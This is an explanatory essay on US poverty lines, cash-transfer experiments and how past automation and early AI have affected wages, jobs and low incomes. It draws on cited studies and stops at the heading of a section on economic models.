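Green's multiplier is wrong because, as Noahpinion points out, his food share leaves out restaurant meals, which the original one-third included. With all food at 12.9 percent of spending, the same method gives about $80,000. But the method is unsuitable for setting a minimum, because the food share falls as people become richer, so doubling everyone's income would raise the poverty line. The poorest Americans still spend about a third of their income on food, which would keep the multiplier at three, although some live on savings, so their incomes understate what they can spend.

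Winship argues in *The Real Math of Survival?* that Green's budget treats average spending as the least a family can live on. Rich households pull up averages, and few families spend the average amount on everything. Married parents whose children were all under six spent $92,222 on taxes and the categories Green named in 2023, compared with $114,652 in Green's budget. Family incomes are also higher than Green implied. Green compared the line with the median income of all households, about $80,000, but those households include students and retirees living alone. The median for families of four is $125,700, according to Noahpinion.

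A line of $140,000 would therefore count more than half of such families as poor, and AEI's *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025) puts roughly two-thirds of all Americans below it. Direct measures of hardship are far lower. Noahpinion reports that about 10 percent of married-couple households have some food insecurity, 8 percent of Americans lack health insurance and 14 percent of children live in overcrowded homes. Green later accepted that $140,000 was not a good national poverty line, according to Economist Writing Every Day.

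The critics were less convincing when they compared Green's budget with the SPM line of about $40,000. The SPM subtracts child care, medical and work expenses from income before comparing it with the line, so the line does not include them. A renting family of four that paid $20,000 for child care and $10,567 for health care would need about $72,000 after taxes to reach the 2025 line, before counting work expenses such as commuting. That is still far below $118,009, but well above the figure the critics quoted.

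Critics also disputed Green's claim that a second earner with two children in child care clears only $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The claim holds at New Jersey prices. The median woman who works full time earns $61,020 a year, and if her husband also earned the median, about $1,300 a month of her pay would be left after federal taxes and Green's child care costs. The claim fails in cheaper places. Economist Writing Every Day's *Poverty lines are hard to define but wherever you set them* (2025) uses Lynchburg as a typical city and finds that about $4,000 a month would be left after child care but before tax.

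Horpedahl adds that full-time child care lasts at most about five years per child, while the second earner may work for 40 years. But parents pay for it when they are young and have little saved, and they cannot easily borrow against later earnings. Some readers noted that spending data leave out couples who have no children because they cannot afford them, and parents who rely on a grandmother because a nursery costs too much. The dispute shows that families with young children in expensive places are under serious financial strain, but not that most Americans are poor.

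### What AI and robots could make cheaper

Cheaper televisions will not help the poor much more, because few households spend much on them. Larger savings would have to come from food, housing, transport and care, which take up most of a low income.

Food prices are the easiest for automation to lower, because robots could pick crops, drive trucks and cook meals, and farmland is a small part of what a restaurant meal costs. Self-driving cars could replace a family's second car if rides became cheap enough, though people in thinly populated areas would probably wait longer and pay more.

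Automation can make homes cheaper to build, but it cannot produce more land near good jobs. Suppose a house costs $600,000, including $350,000 for the land. If robots halve the cost of construction and the price of land stays the same, the total falls to $475,000, a reduction of 21 percent. But if the city permits no additional homes, buyers can offer the money they save on construction to the landowner, and the total may hardly fall, as Henry George would have predicted. If the city allows apartments on the same lot, cheaper construction can produce more homes and spread the cost of the land among them. AI might also reduce competition for land in expensive cities by letting more people work far from them.

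Automation could lower the cost of some medical care, but not all of it. Software can take over paperwork and much of diagnosis, and another consultation with an AI system could cost very little. Robots might eventually help with nursing. But patients will pay less only if regulators allow these systems to replace human work and competition forces providers to pass on the savings. A patent can also keep a new drug expensive for years, even if an AI system designed it.

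Child care is harder still, because the law limits how many young children one adult may look after, and many parents want a person to do it even if a machine could. If automation lowered wages in other jobs, care might become cheaper because more people would compete to provide it. That would be cost disease in reverse, and it would help parents who still had good incomes by lowering the pay of the people who care for their children.

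No amount of production can give everyone a home in the best school district, because parents judge districts against one another. AI could also become a necessity if employers and schools come to assume that everyone has a capable AI assistant. A family without one would then be at a disadvantage, much as a family without internet access is today. A cheap subscription would be a small burden, but the best systems may be expensive.

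## What cash benefits and cash trials have done to poverty

A government can change the incomes of poor households within months, before technology changes much. Comparing poverty before and after a change in benefits, or between people who got the money and similar people who did not, shows how much transfers can reduce poverty without growth. The main complication is that people may work less, save less or live differently once they have the money.

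### What each program did in 2025

About 44 million Americans were poor in 2025 under the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM). The Census Bureau also recalculates that number with one benefit, tax or expense left out at a time, and the Congressional Research Service reports the results.

| Item | Effect on the number of poor people, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Social Security | 28.8 million fewer |
| Refundable tax credits | 6.1 million fewer |
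| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3.1 million fewer |
| Payroll taxes | 4.5 million more |
| Work and child care expenses | 4.0 million more |

Without Social Security, and with nothing else changed, about 73 million people would have been poor, or nearly 22 percent of the population. Social Security kept 21.0 million people aged 65 or older above the poverty line, along with 6.6 million aged 18 to 64 and 1.3 million children. Some of those under 65 received disability benefits, and others lived with an older relative who had a pension.

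Social Security reduces poverty so much partly because it is so big. It paid out $1.44 trillion, or about $50,000 for each person it kept out of poverty. The amount per person is that high because much of the money goes to retirees who would not be poor without it. SNAP paid out $95.8 billion, or about $31,000 for each person it kept out of poverty.

The rows cannot be added to get the benefits' combined effect. If a family is $500 above the poverty line and receives $3,000 in tax credits and $2,000 in SNAP, losing either benefit would make it poor, so it counts in both rows. A family with the same benefits that is $4,000 above the line counts in neither row, although losing both benefits would make it poor.

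Like poverty rates based on market income, these figures don't account for changes in behavior. Without Social Security, many people would have saved more or retired later, so fewer than 28.8 million would have become poor. The SNAP figure also has an error in the other direction, because the survey behind the SPM misses more than half of SNAP benefits. Some families that SNAP lifted above the poverty line therefore look poor in the data. This problem is much smaller for Social Security, since the survey captures about 93 percent of its benefits.

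### Older people and Social Security

In 1966, the official poverty rate was 28.5 percent among people aged 65 and over, 17.6 percent among children and 10.5 percent among adults aged 18 to 64. By 1974 the rate for older people had fallen to 14.6 percent. The other two rates had each fallen by only 2.2 percentage points.

All three groups lived in the same growing economy, but only older people depended heavily on Social Security. Congress raised its benefits by 15 percent in 1970, 10 percent in 1971 and 20 percent in 1972, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the fall in older people's poverty rate mainly to these larger benefits. In Burkhauser and Corinth's long-run series, poverty among older people, measured by market income, had risen between 1959 and 1967, perhaps partly because pensions allowed more of them to stop working.

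Growth helped pay for the increases in Social Security benefits, because the program is funded by a tax on wages and wages had been rising. But retirees shared in that growth only because Congress voted to raise their benefits.

### The Child Tax Credit of 2021

Before 2021, the Child Tax Credit was worth up to $2,000 per child, and parents with very low earnings got little or none of it. For 2021, Congress raised the maximum to $3,600 and extended the full amount to parents with no earnings. Most families with children received monthly payments of up to $300 per child, according to Spotlight on Poverty. The expansion lapsed after a year, when Democrats could not overcome united Republican opposition to extending it.

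The child poverty rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure was 12.6 percent in 2019, 5.2 percent in 2021 and 12.4 percent in 2022, in the figures the Census Bureau first published. In 2025 it was 13.4 percent. Child poverty fell by more than half and returned to its old level within three years, too quickly for any change in technology to explain. The expanded Child Tax Credit contributed to the fall, as did stimulus payments and more generous food assistance in 2021.

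*Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies of the expansion. Those studies clearly show that it reduced poverty and several kinds of hardship, but their findings conflict on whether it improved parents' mental health.

A permanent expansion of the credit might have reduced child poverty less. The economists Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues simulated one in 2021 and estimated that it would cut child poverty by 34 percent if parents kept working as before. But the old credit had rewarded work, and they predicted that without that reward 1.5 million parents would leave their jobs and child poverty would fall by only 22 percent. The real expansion could not test this prediction, because few parents would give up a job for six months of payments.

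### Alaska's dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's returns. This is the closest American example of a whole population sharing the income from a public asset.

Alaska's dividend was only $1,606 per person in 2019 (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). A family of four received $6,424, about a quarter of the official poverty line for a family of that size. That could lift the family out of poverty only if its other cash income was already at least three-quarters of the line.

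In 2022 the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that residents' extra spending created jobs for others. The dividend's effect on rents and other prices is hard to isolate because the oil industry also affects Alaska's wages and housing costs.

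### Whether benefits discourage work

A benefit can discourage work in two ways. It gives people money, so they can afford to work less. If it also shrinks as they earn more, each hour of work adds less to their income. When a benefit falls by 30 cents for every dollar earned, a job at $15 an hour adds only $10.50 an hour. At very low incomes, the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people with earnings, instead grows as they earn more.

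Food stamps provide some of the strongest evidence of harm. The program reached different counties at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, so Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2012) could compare similar families with and without access to it. According to Burkhauser and Corinth, the comparison showed that receiving food stamps cut hours worked by more than half in households headed by women. This estimate covers only women who took up the benefit, so the average effect on all such households was smaller. It also concerns one group half a century ago, when far fewer mothers had jobs.

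Results for other programs vary widely. Burkhauser and Corinth cite one study in which winning Oregon's lottery for public health insurance had no clear effect on employment, and another in which more people worked after Tennessee removed many adults from its public health insurance. Studies of the Earned Income Tax Credit have often found that it draws single mothers into work, but Vivalt and colleagues note a dispute over how much of the increase was due to welfare reform and a strong economy in the same period.

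Adding up such estimates would not show how much poverty there would be without a safety net. As Burkhauser and Corinth argue, programs interact with one another and with attitudes toward work and marriage, and a study of one program in one place misses these interactions.

Randomized trials avoid some of these problems because recipients are chosen at random. The US government ran four between 1968 and 1980 to test a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as earnings rise. The results were hard to trust because there were errors in the random assignment, some participants dropped out, and some underreported their incomes.

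### A thousand dollars a month

The largest modern American trial began in November 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Chicago and Dallas. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 in 2019. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. About 96 percent were still answering the main survey near the end of the trial.

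Vivalt and colleagues compared the two groups.

| Outcome | Effect of the extra $950 a month |
|---|---|
| Recipient's income, excluding the payments | −$1,800 a year (about 5%) |
| Household income, excluding the payments | −$3,200 a year (about 7%) |
| Share of recipients with a job | −4.1 percentage points |
| Recipient's working hours | −1.3 a week |
| Recipient's and partner's hours combined | −2.5 a week |

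The extra payments came to $11,400 a year. The household's other income was $3,200 lower than it would have been without them, so total income rose by about $8,200, or 72 cents for each dollar paid. An estimate that ignored changes in work would overstate the gain.

The estimate for household income is less certain than the one for recipients' own income. When people gave a single number for the whole household's income, the drop was $4,300, which would leave a gain of 62 cents per dollar. Vivalt and colleagues scaled down the drop because the same kind of question had exaggerated the fall in recipients' own incomes, compared with detailed questions and employers' records.

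Vivalt and colleagues first estimated a fall in employment of 2.0 percentage points, and now estimate 4.1. The new estimate combines their survey, which alone gives a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to the state, which give 6.6. Those reports leave out most gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. The payments did not lead to better jobs, and the study can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients also did not start more businesses or earn significantly more degrees. More free time can be a benefit to someone with an exhausting job, although no poverty measure counts it.

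The effect on work grew during the trial and shrank toward the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, the differences in employment and earnings were no longer statistically significant. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, describes plans to follow these outcomes through March 2026. The later data should show whether time away from work did lasting harm.

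Recipients had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains then disappeared, and their physical health was largely unchanged, according to The Hill. They became 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, from a base of 31 percent. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that more visits to doctors may have led to more diagnoses, though people who were not working may also have become more likely to describe themselves as disabled.

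*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received cash spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. The families were also more likely to move, but most measures of neighborhood quality did not improve.

A follow-up study, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), found that the other members of a recipient's household had a combined income about $1,700 a year lower than their counterparts in the control group. Partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job. But other household members were more likely to be in education or training, which could raise their earnings later.

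Trials with smaller payments have mostly found smaller effects on work. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month for nine months had no significant effect on employment or hours. A two-year program in Compton, California, paid about $450 a month and led to moderate falls in income from other sources and in spending, which is puzzling because people with more money normally spend more.

### Baby's First Years

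Baby's First Years tested whether money in early childhood helps children develop. Researchers recruited 1,000 mothers in hospitals in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul soon after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019. All had incomes below the federal poverty line. The researchers randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20 a month. The payments lasted more than six years.

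The larger payment added about $4,000 a year to household incomes that averaged $22,000. Magnuson and colleagues found that it reduced poverty moderately over the first three years. In the surveys that measured income, family incomes, including the payments, averaged 105 percent of the poverty line in the higher-payment group and 98 percent in the other group. Mothers showed no sign of working less.

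Yet these mothers did not report less hardship, including trouble affording food, and they were no less stressed or depressed. They did read, play and tell stories with their children more often. They spent about a quarter of the money on things for the children, such as books, toys, clothes and diapers.

At age four, the children did no better on any of the study's main outcomes: language, self-control and planning, emotional and behavioral problems, and a measure of brain activity. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development*, also found no improvement in early reading skills or spatial reasoning.

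Noble and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly three points on an IQ-style scale, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The payments may also have been too small to change much, since 91 percent of the families still had incomes below twice the poverty line when the children were four, and inflation had cut the value of the money by about 18 percent.

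Pandemic aid could also have hidden an effect. In 2021 the average mother in the study was eligible for about $15,000 from tax credits and stimulus payments, whichever group she was in. But the study's cash payments had much the same effects on parents' spending and time with their children before, during and after the pandemic, which counts against this explanation.

Older studies of tax credits and food stamps found that similar amounts of money improved children's test scores, health and later earnings. AEI's *It’s Not Surprising That No-Strings-Attached Cash Didn’t Help Kids* argues that tax credits helped because parents had to work to get them. That cannot explain the results for food stamps, which many parents without jobs receive. Many of the older studies also followed school-age children, so a child's age when the family receives the money may matter.

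Two newer results are slightly more encouraging. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan, 2026) again found no effect on the main measures, but one type of brain wave was stronger in children whose mothers got the larger payment. That analysis was exploratory and compared several types of brain wave, so one difference could easily arise by chance. *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, published in September 2026 by Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI), reported a small change in a chemical marker on the children's DNA that researchers link to better adult health. Neither result shows that the children are healthier or learn more. As of June 2026, the Baby's First Years publication list included no developmental results for the children at age six.

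### If everyone received the money

A trial that pays 1,000 people in areas with millions of residents is too small to change local rents or wages, and its money comes from donors and research grants rather than new taxes. A national program could affect rents, wages and taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 266 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. People who paid more in new taxes than they received might also change how much they worked, and no trial has measured that effect.

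Wages could rise or fall. If a national payment led 4 percent of low-paid workers to leave their jobs, employers might raise pay to replace them, or they might buy machines instead. Recipients' spending could also create jobs, as Jones and Marinescu suggest it did in Alaska. Rents could rise, mainly in cities that build little housing.

The OpenResearch trial also lasted only three years. In *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the trial, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the philanthropist John Arnold, who suspects that a trial would have to last at least five years to show how people would respond to permanent payments. Someone with a lifelong income might leave work for good or spend years training for a better job. Mowshowitz adds that recipients may enjoy the money partly because it moves them ahead of their neighbors, which it would not do if everyone received the same payment.

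The trial's participants also differed from many people who are poor now. OpenResearch excluded households that received disability benefits and everyone over 40, while more than half of the officially poor live in families where nobody works. A retired or disabled person has no earnings to give up, so they would not lose the 28 cents per dollar that working-age households lost. They would keep nearly the whole payment unless rents rose or other benefits shrank in response.

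## What past automation and early AI did to low incomes

Automation affects low incomes through pay, jobs and prices. It does so more slowly than cash benefits, so its effects are harder to separate from other changes over the same period. Britain's industrialization provides the longest record. Studies of industrial robots cover a decade or two, and the evidence on AI mostly dates from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

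### Britain from 1780 to 1900

British manufacturers began to mechanize cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and steam engines and power looms followed. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

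Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In Robert Allen's figures for Britain, the labor share fell from about 60 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. By 1900 the labor share had returned to about 60 percent.

Allen explains both periods by the demand for capital. The new technology required a lot of capital, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Owners invested part of their profits, and wages caught up once the country had built enough machines, factories and railroads. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Cheap American grain helped raise real wages after 1870. If these historians are right,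 machines had less to do with both the stagnation and the recovery than Allen argues.

Economic historians also disagree about the size of the gap between wages and output. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated Allen's output figure and listed several rival estimates of earnings, the lowest of which is Charles Feinstein's.

| Britain, 1780–1840 | Growth |
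|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | 46.5% |

Earnings grew less than a third as much as output per worker by Feinstein's estimate, but more by Clark's. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's series, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's.

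Crafts accepts Allen's wage data but not his finding that the labor share fell, and estimates that it rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. The two reach different results because they adjust wages with different prices. Britain produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper, and exported much of it. Workers spent their pay on other things, such as food, so their living standards could lag behind output even while employers paid the same share of their revenue in wages. A similar difference between price indexes explains part of the gap between American pay and productivity after 1979.

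According to Crafts's figures, real earnings, which determine how much a poor family can buy, rose by only 11.6 percent in the 50 years after 1770. Output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent, so workers would have gained little even if their earnings had risen as fast. The population was also growing three times as fast as before, and Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

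Britain's industrial revolution is weak evidence about the effects of a sudden boom, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the six decades after 1770, far more slowly than in the United States since the Second World War. It does show that ordinary workers can wait decades for a substantial gain from new machines.

### Weavers and their families

Some workers did much worse than the average. Handloom weavers at first gained from mechanization because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper. But their wages and working conditions deteriorated when factories installed power looms, according to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers, but later changed his mind.

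Cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, according to *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more valuable. A weaver could gain when the step before weaving was automated, but not when weaving itself was.

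Wage series leave out people without wages and show little about how many people each wage supported. Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of city life. By this broader measure, working-class families were on average less than 15 percent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Horrell and Humphries (1992), in *Old questions, new data, and alternative perspectives*, used the household accounts of 1,350 married couples and confirmed that families made material progress, but found large differences between occupations and regions.

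Higher pay could also come with worse living conditions. According to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, life expectancy at birth around 1840 was 25 years in Manchester, the center of the cotton industry, and 45 in rural Surrey. Crowding and disease in fast-growing cities probably explain much of the difference, but a family that moved to Manchester for a mill job had to live with both. An income-based poverty measure would have counted only the higher wage.

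### Industrial robots in the United States

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied robots that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. American companies added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, to see whether pay and employment changed more where local industries adopted robots faster.

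An industry might buy robots because it is already struggling, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how fast each of 19 industries adopted robots in five European countries. They then combined these rates with each American area's earlier mix of industries to predict its exposure to robots. Detroit, with its car plants, had the highest exposure.

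| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In an exposed area | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Average wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

The local estimates compare an exposed area with an unexposed one. The national estimates are smaller because people everywhere can buy the cheaper goods that robots make and receive some of the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe these wider gains, so they estimated them with a model of trade between areas, which makes the national figures less certain than the local ones.

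If robots cut pay by 1 percent in one town and lower prices by 1 percent everywhere, workers in that town are no worse off than before, and workers in other towns are 1 percent better off. A comparison of the towns would show a 1 percent loss in the exposed town, the same result as if prices had not changed and its workers had become poorer.

The pay losses were largest in the lower part of the wage distribution. Across all workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo found statistically significant losses only below the 35th percentile of wages. Among workers without a college degree, the losses extended to the 85th percentile. Jobs also disappeared outside factories, in construction, retail and personal services, probably because people who had lost work or pay spent less locally.

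About three-quarters of the people who lost work left the labor force, meaning they were no longer looking for a job. More people in exposed areas received Social Security retirement and disability benefits and other government transfers. These payments rose under existing law and may have kept some of the affected families out of poverty. House prices and rents also fell, which helped tenants but made homeowners poorer.

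The study does not estimate the effect on poverty, but its figures give a rough upper limit. If everyone who lost a job had become poor along with one relative, the national poverty rate would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. Based on the wage coefficient that Hoynes and colleagues estimated for 1967 to 2003, lower pay would have added less than 0.1 points. The effect on the national rate was therefore small, but one robot per thousand workers is a small amount of automation, and the losses were concentrated in a few places.

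Car manufacturing is the main reason to doubt the results, because it accounts for 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots between areas. Anything else that hurt car towns in those years could look like an effect of robots. But robots in other industries had similar estimated effects, and the results held when Detroit was excluded. Exposed areas had also followed much the same trends as others between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

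Other machinery did not have the same effect. Jobs and pay generally did not fall in areas whose industries invested heavily in computers or in capital overall, and in some estimates these areas did better than others. So the harm seems to come from machines that take over workers' tasks rather than from investment in general.

Acemoglu and Restrepo later studied how a wider range of automation had affected American wage inequality since 1980. *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) reports that their 2022 study found that pay and employment fell substantially among workers whose tasks machines took over, especially at the bottom of the wage distribution. Robots and other specialized machinery contributed most to the change. The regional studies of poverty found that the official poverty rate tends to rise when low wages fall relative to the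 median.

Automation can still raise a country's average wage while low wages fall. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in the average US real wage between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it.

### Robots in Europe

European studies have often found less harm. According to Doorley and colleagues, the economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found tiny effects on local labor markets in Germany, which has more robots than any other European country. Studies of individual companies in Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain found that companies that adopted robots hired more people and paid more. But the adopters were often already more productive, and their competitors cut jobs, so gains for workers at one company may cause losses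 for workers at another.

Doorley and colleagues estimated how robots changed household incomes in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018. They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education, and measured each group's exposure to robots by how much of the routine work it did in industries that were adding them. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between groups), wages fell about 4 percent relative to other groups, and the share of people with a job fell about 2 percentage points.

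In Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Hungary and Poland, the estimated wage losses exceeded 5 percent among the lowest-paid groups, about twice the loss among the best-paid. Doorley and colleagues then used a computer model of each country's tax and benefit rules to calculate what households would have received without the additional robots.

The inequality figures here are changes in the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income and one when a single person has all of it. In Germany, robots raised the inequality of household market income by 3.7 percent, but benefits offset almost the whole increase. Across the 14 countries, the effect on the inequality of disposable income ranged from a fall of 1.2 percent to a rise of 1.5 percent. Taxes made little difference, and benefits generally offset more of the losses in Western than in Eastern Europe.

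However, inequality can stay the same while people become poorer. In the model, lower wages reduced inequality in most countries by bringing workers' incomes closer to those of pensioners and others on fixed incomes, but nobody at the bottom received more money. A fall in median income can likewise reduce relative poverty without raising the incomes of the poor.

The household estimates may also overstate the harm. The comparison shows only how much worse exposed groups did than others, but the simulation treats the whole difference as a loss. If robots also raised everyone's pay by making companies more productive, the true losses would be smaller. However, the study may understate the rise in inequality because it leaves out any increase in income from capital, which would mostly have gone to richer households.

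In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) used Dutch national records for 2000 to 2016 to follow individual workers and identify years when a company suddenly spent much more on automation. Over the next five years, the company's existing workers lost wages equal to about 10 percent of one year's earnings, or 2 percent a year on average. An earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*, put the five-year loss at 8 percent. It attributed the loss to fewer days of work, since daily wages barely changed, and found that benefits replaced only part of the lost wages.

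These average losses are too small to make many families poor, but the averages include workers who kept their jobs and lost nothing. In the published version of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found larger losses among older workers and those with a middle level of education. Companies' investment in computers caused no such losses, which agrees with the American evidence that robots and computers affect workers differently. Automation also displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs did.

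These studies measure pay, jobs, benefits and inequality, but none estimates how many people automation pushed into poverty or lifted out of it. They also provide little evidence about poor households in which nobody worked to begin with. Robots might help such households by making goods cheaper, but people whose benefits rise each year in line with prices would gain little, because lower inflation also means a smaller increase in their benefits.

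### Computers and the skill a job requires

Computers took over routine office tasks without always reducing the number of jobs. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both did a lot of routine work 40 years ago. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their numbers fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent, but their numbers rose 175 percent.

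Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, leaving the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and moving goods, which many more people could do, so employers could pay less.

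The same pattern appears in their data on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise that an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent, and employment tended to fall. The measure of expertise is approximate because it is based on the vocabulary in job descriptions, on the theory that specialized tasks need specialized words.

Making jobs simpler has mixed effects on people with low incomes. A person without qualifications may get a job that was previously out of reach, which can lift a family out of poverty even at a modest wage. People who already did that job may see their pay fall. If AI lets less trained people do some of the work of nurses or technicians, the new workers could gain much more than they would from another warehouse job, though the nurses and technicians might be worse off.

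New kinds of work also appear as old ones decline, but Autor and Thompson point out that the new jobs usually go to different people. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

### AI and young office workers

The jobs most exposed to AI are different from the ones that robots took over. To measure exposure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, started with 2023 ratings of which work tasks a language model could help people do at least twice as fast. It then checked which of those tasks its customers were using Claude for at work, and gave more weight to tasks that Claude did by itself than to those where it assisted a person.

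By this measure, AI covered 75 percent of computer programmers' work and 67 percent of data entry workers' work. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more, on average, than workers with no measured exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The unexposed group, about 30 percent of all workers, includes cooks, dishwashers and bartenders. Monroe's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (2025) also finds higher exposure among better-paid Americans, though the result depends on how they use AI.

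Early job losses from AI may therefore fall mostly on people well above the poverty line. For example, if both parents in a family of four earn $61,020, the median for women who work full time, and one loses their job, the other's pay is still nearly twice the official poverty line. But some exposed workers earn much less than average. Customer service agents and data entry workers are among the most exposed, and many have modest pay and little saved.

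Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment up to early 2026 among the workers most exposed to AI, compared with workers who had no exposure. The comparison could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. It would have missed a rise in unemployment that affected both groups equally, for example if office workers lost their jobs and stopped eating in restaurants, and restaurant workers then lost theirs. The Budget Lab at Yale also found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US had not changed unusually.

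There are some signs that AI has harmed young workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Anthropic found in a government survey that the rate at which people of the same age started new jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower, on average, than in 2022. It found no such fall among older workers.

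The 14 percent figure is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have taken other jobs, stayed where they were or gone back to school. A graduate who cannot find an office job may live with parents and share their income, in which case poverty statistics will not show the setback. A graduate with no family to rely on could easily become poor.

Both studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so they share the limits of the robot studies. They cannot show whether AI has made the whole country richer or whether its gains have reached people without jobs. Anthropic's usage data also cover only its own models, and its 2023 ratings predate the AI agents that can now do long tasks by themselves. A measure based on current models would probably show more exposed work.

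### Restaurants, shops and care

Workers whom AI cannot yet replace may still gain or lose when other people's pay changes. In January 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued that low-paid workers would benefit. *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026) reports her reasoning that AI already enhances one job in ten, and that people in those jobs earn more and spend some of the extra money on local restaurants and other services. Demand for low-skilled work then rises, and total employment seems to increase slightly.

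Earlier technology booms offer some support for the idea that growth from automation would reduce poverty. Bove cites research from San Francisco in which each new technology job came with 4.4 other local jobs, for workers ranging from cooks and shop clerks to teachers and dentists. That figure cannot simply be applied to a whole country, because some of the people who took those jobs had probably left similar ones elsewhere. New technology workers also raise rents where housing is scarce, which can use up a cook's higher pay.

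The same mechanism can work in reverse. The American robot study found job losses in retail, construction and personal services in the areas where factory workers had lost jobs and pay. If AI replaces well-paid office workers instead of making them more productive, restaurants near their offices will lose customers. Some of those office workers may then apply for service jobs, which would hold down pay for the people already doing them.

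Georgieva also warned that workers whose jobs AI does not enhance are falling behind in pay and that young people are finding it harder to start their careers. In the United States, the strong growth in low wages since 2019 stopped in 2025. One year of data is not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of a weaker job market, but higher spending by well-paid AI users was not enough to keep the lowest wages rising.

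## Economic models of automation, wages and ownership

Machines have so far taken over only part of the work that people do, so economists use models to estimate what would happen if machines took over most or all of it. Economists make assumptions about how firms produce, how investors behave and who owns what, then calculate the resulting wages and incomes. Predicted wages differ between models mainly because economists make different assumptions about how easily a country can add machines and what else is scarce.

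### The task model

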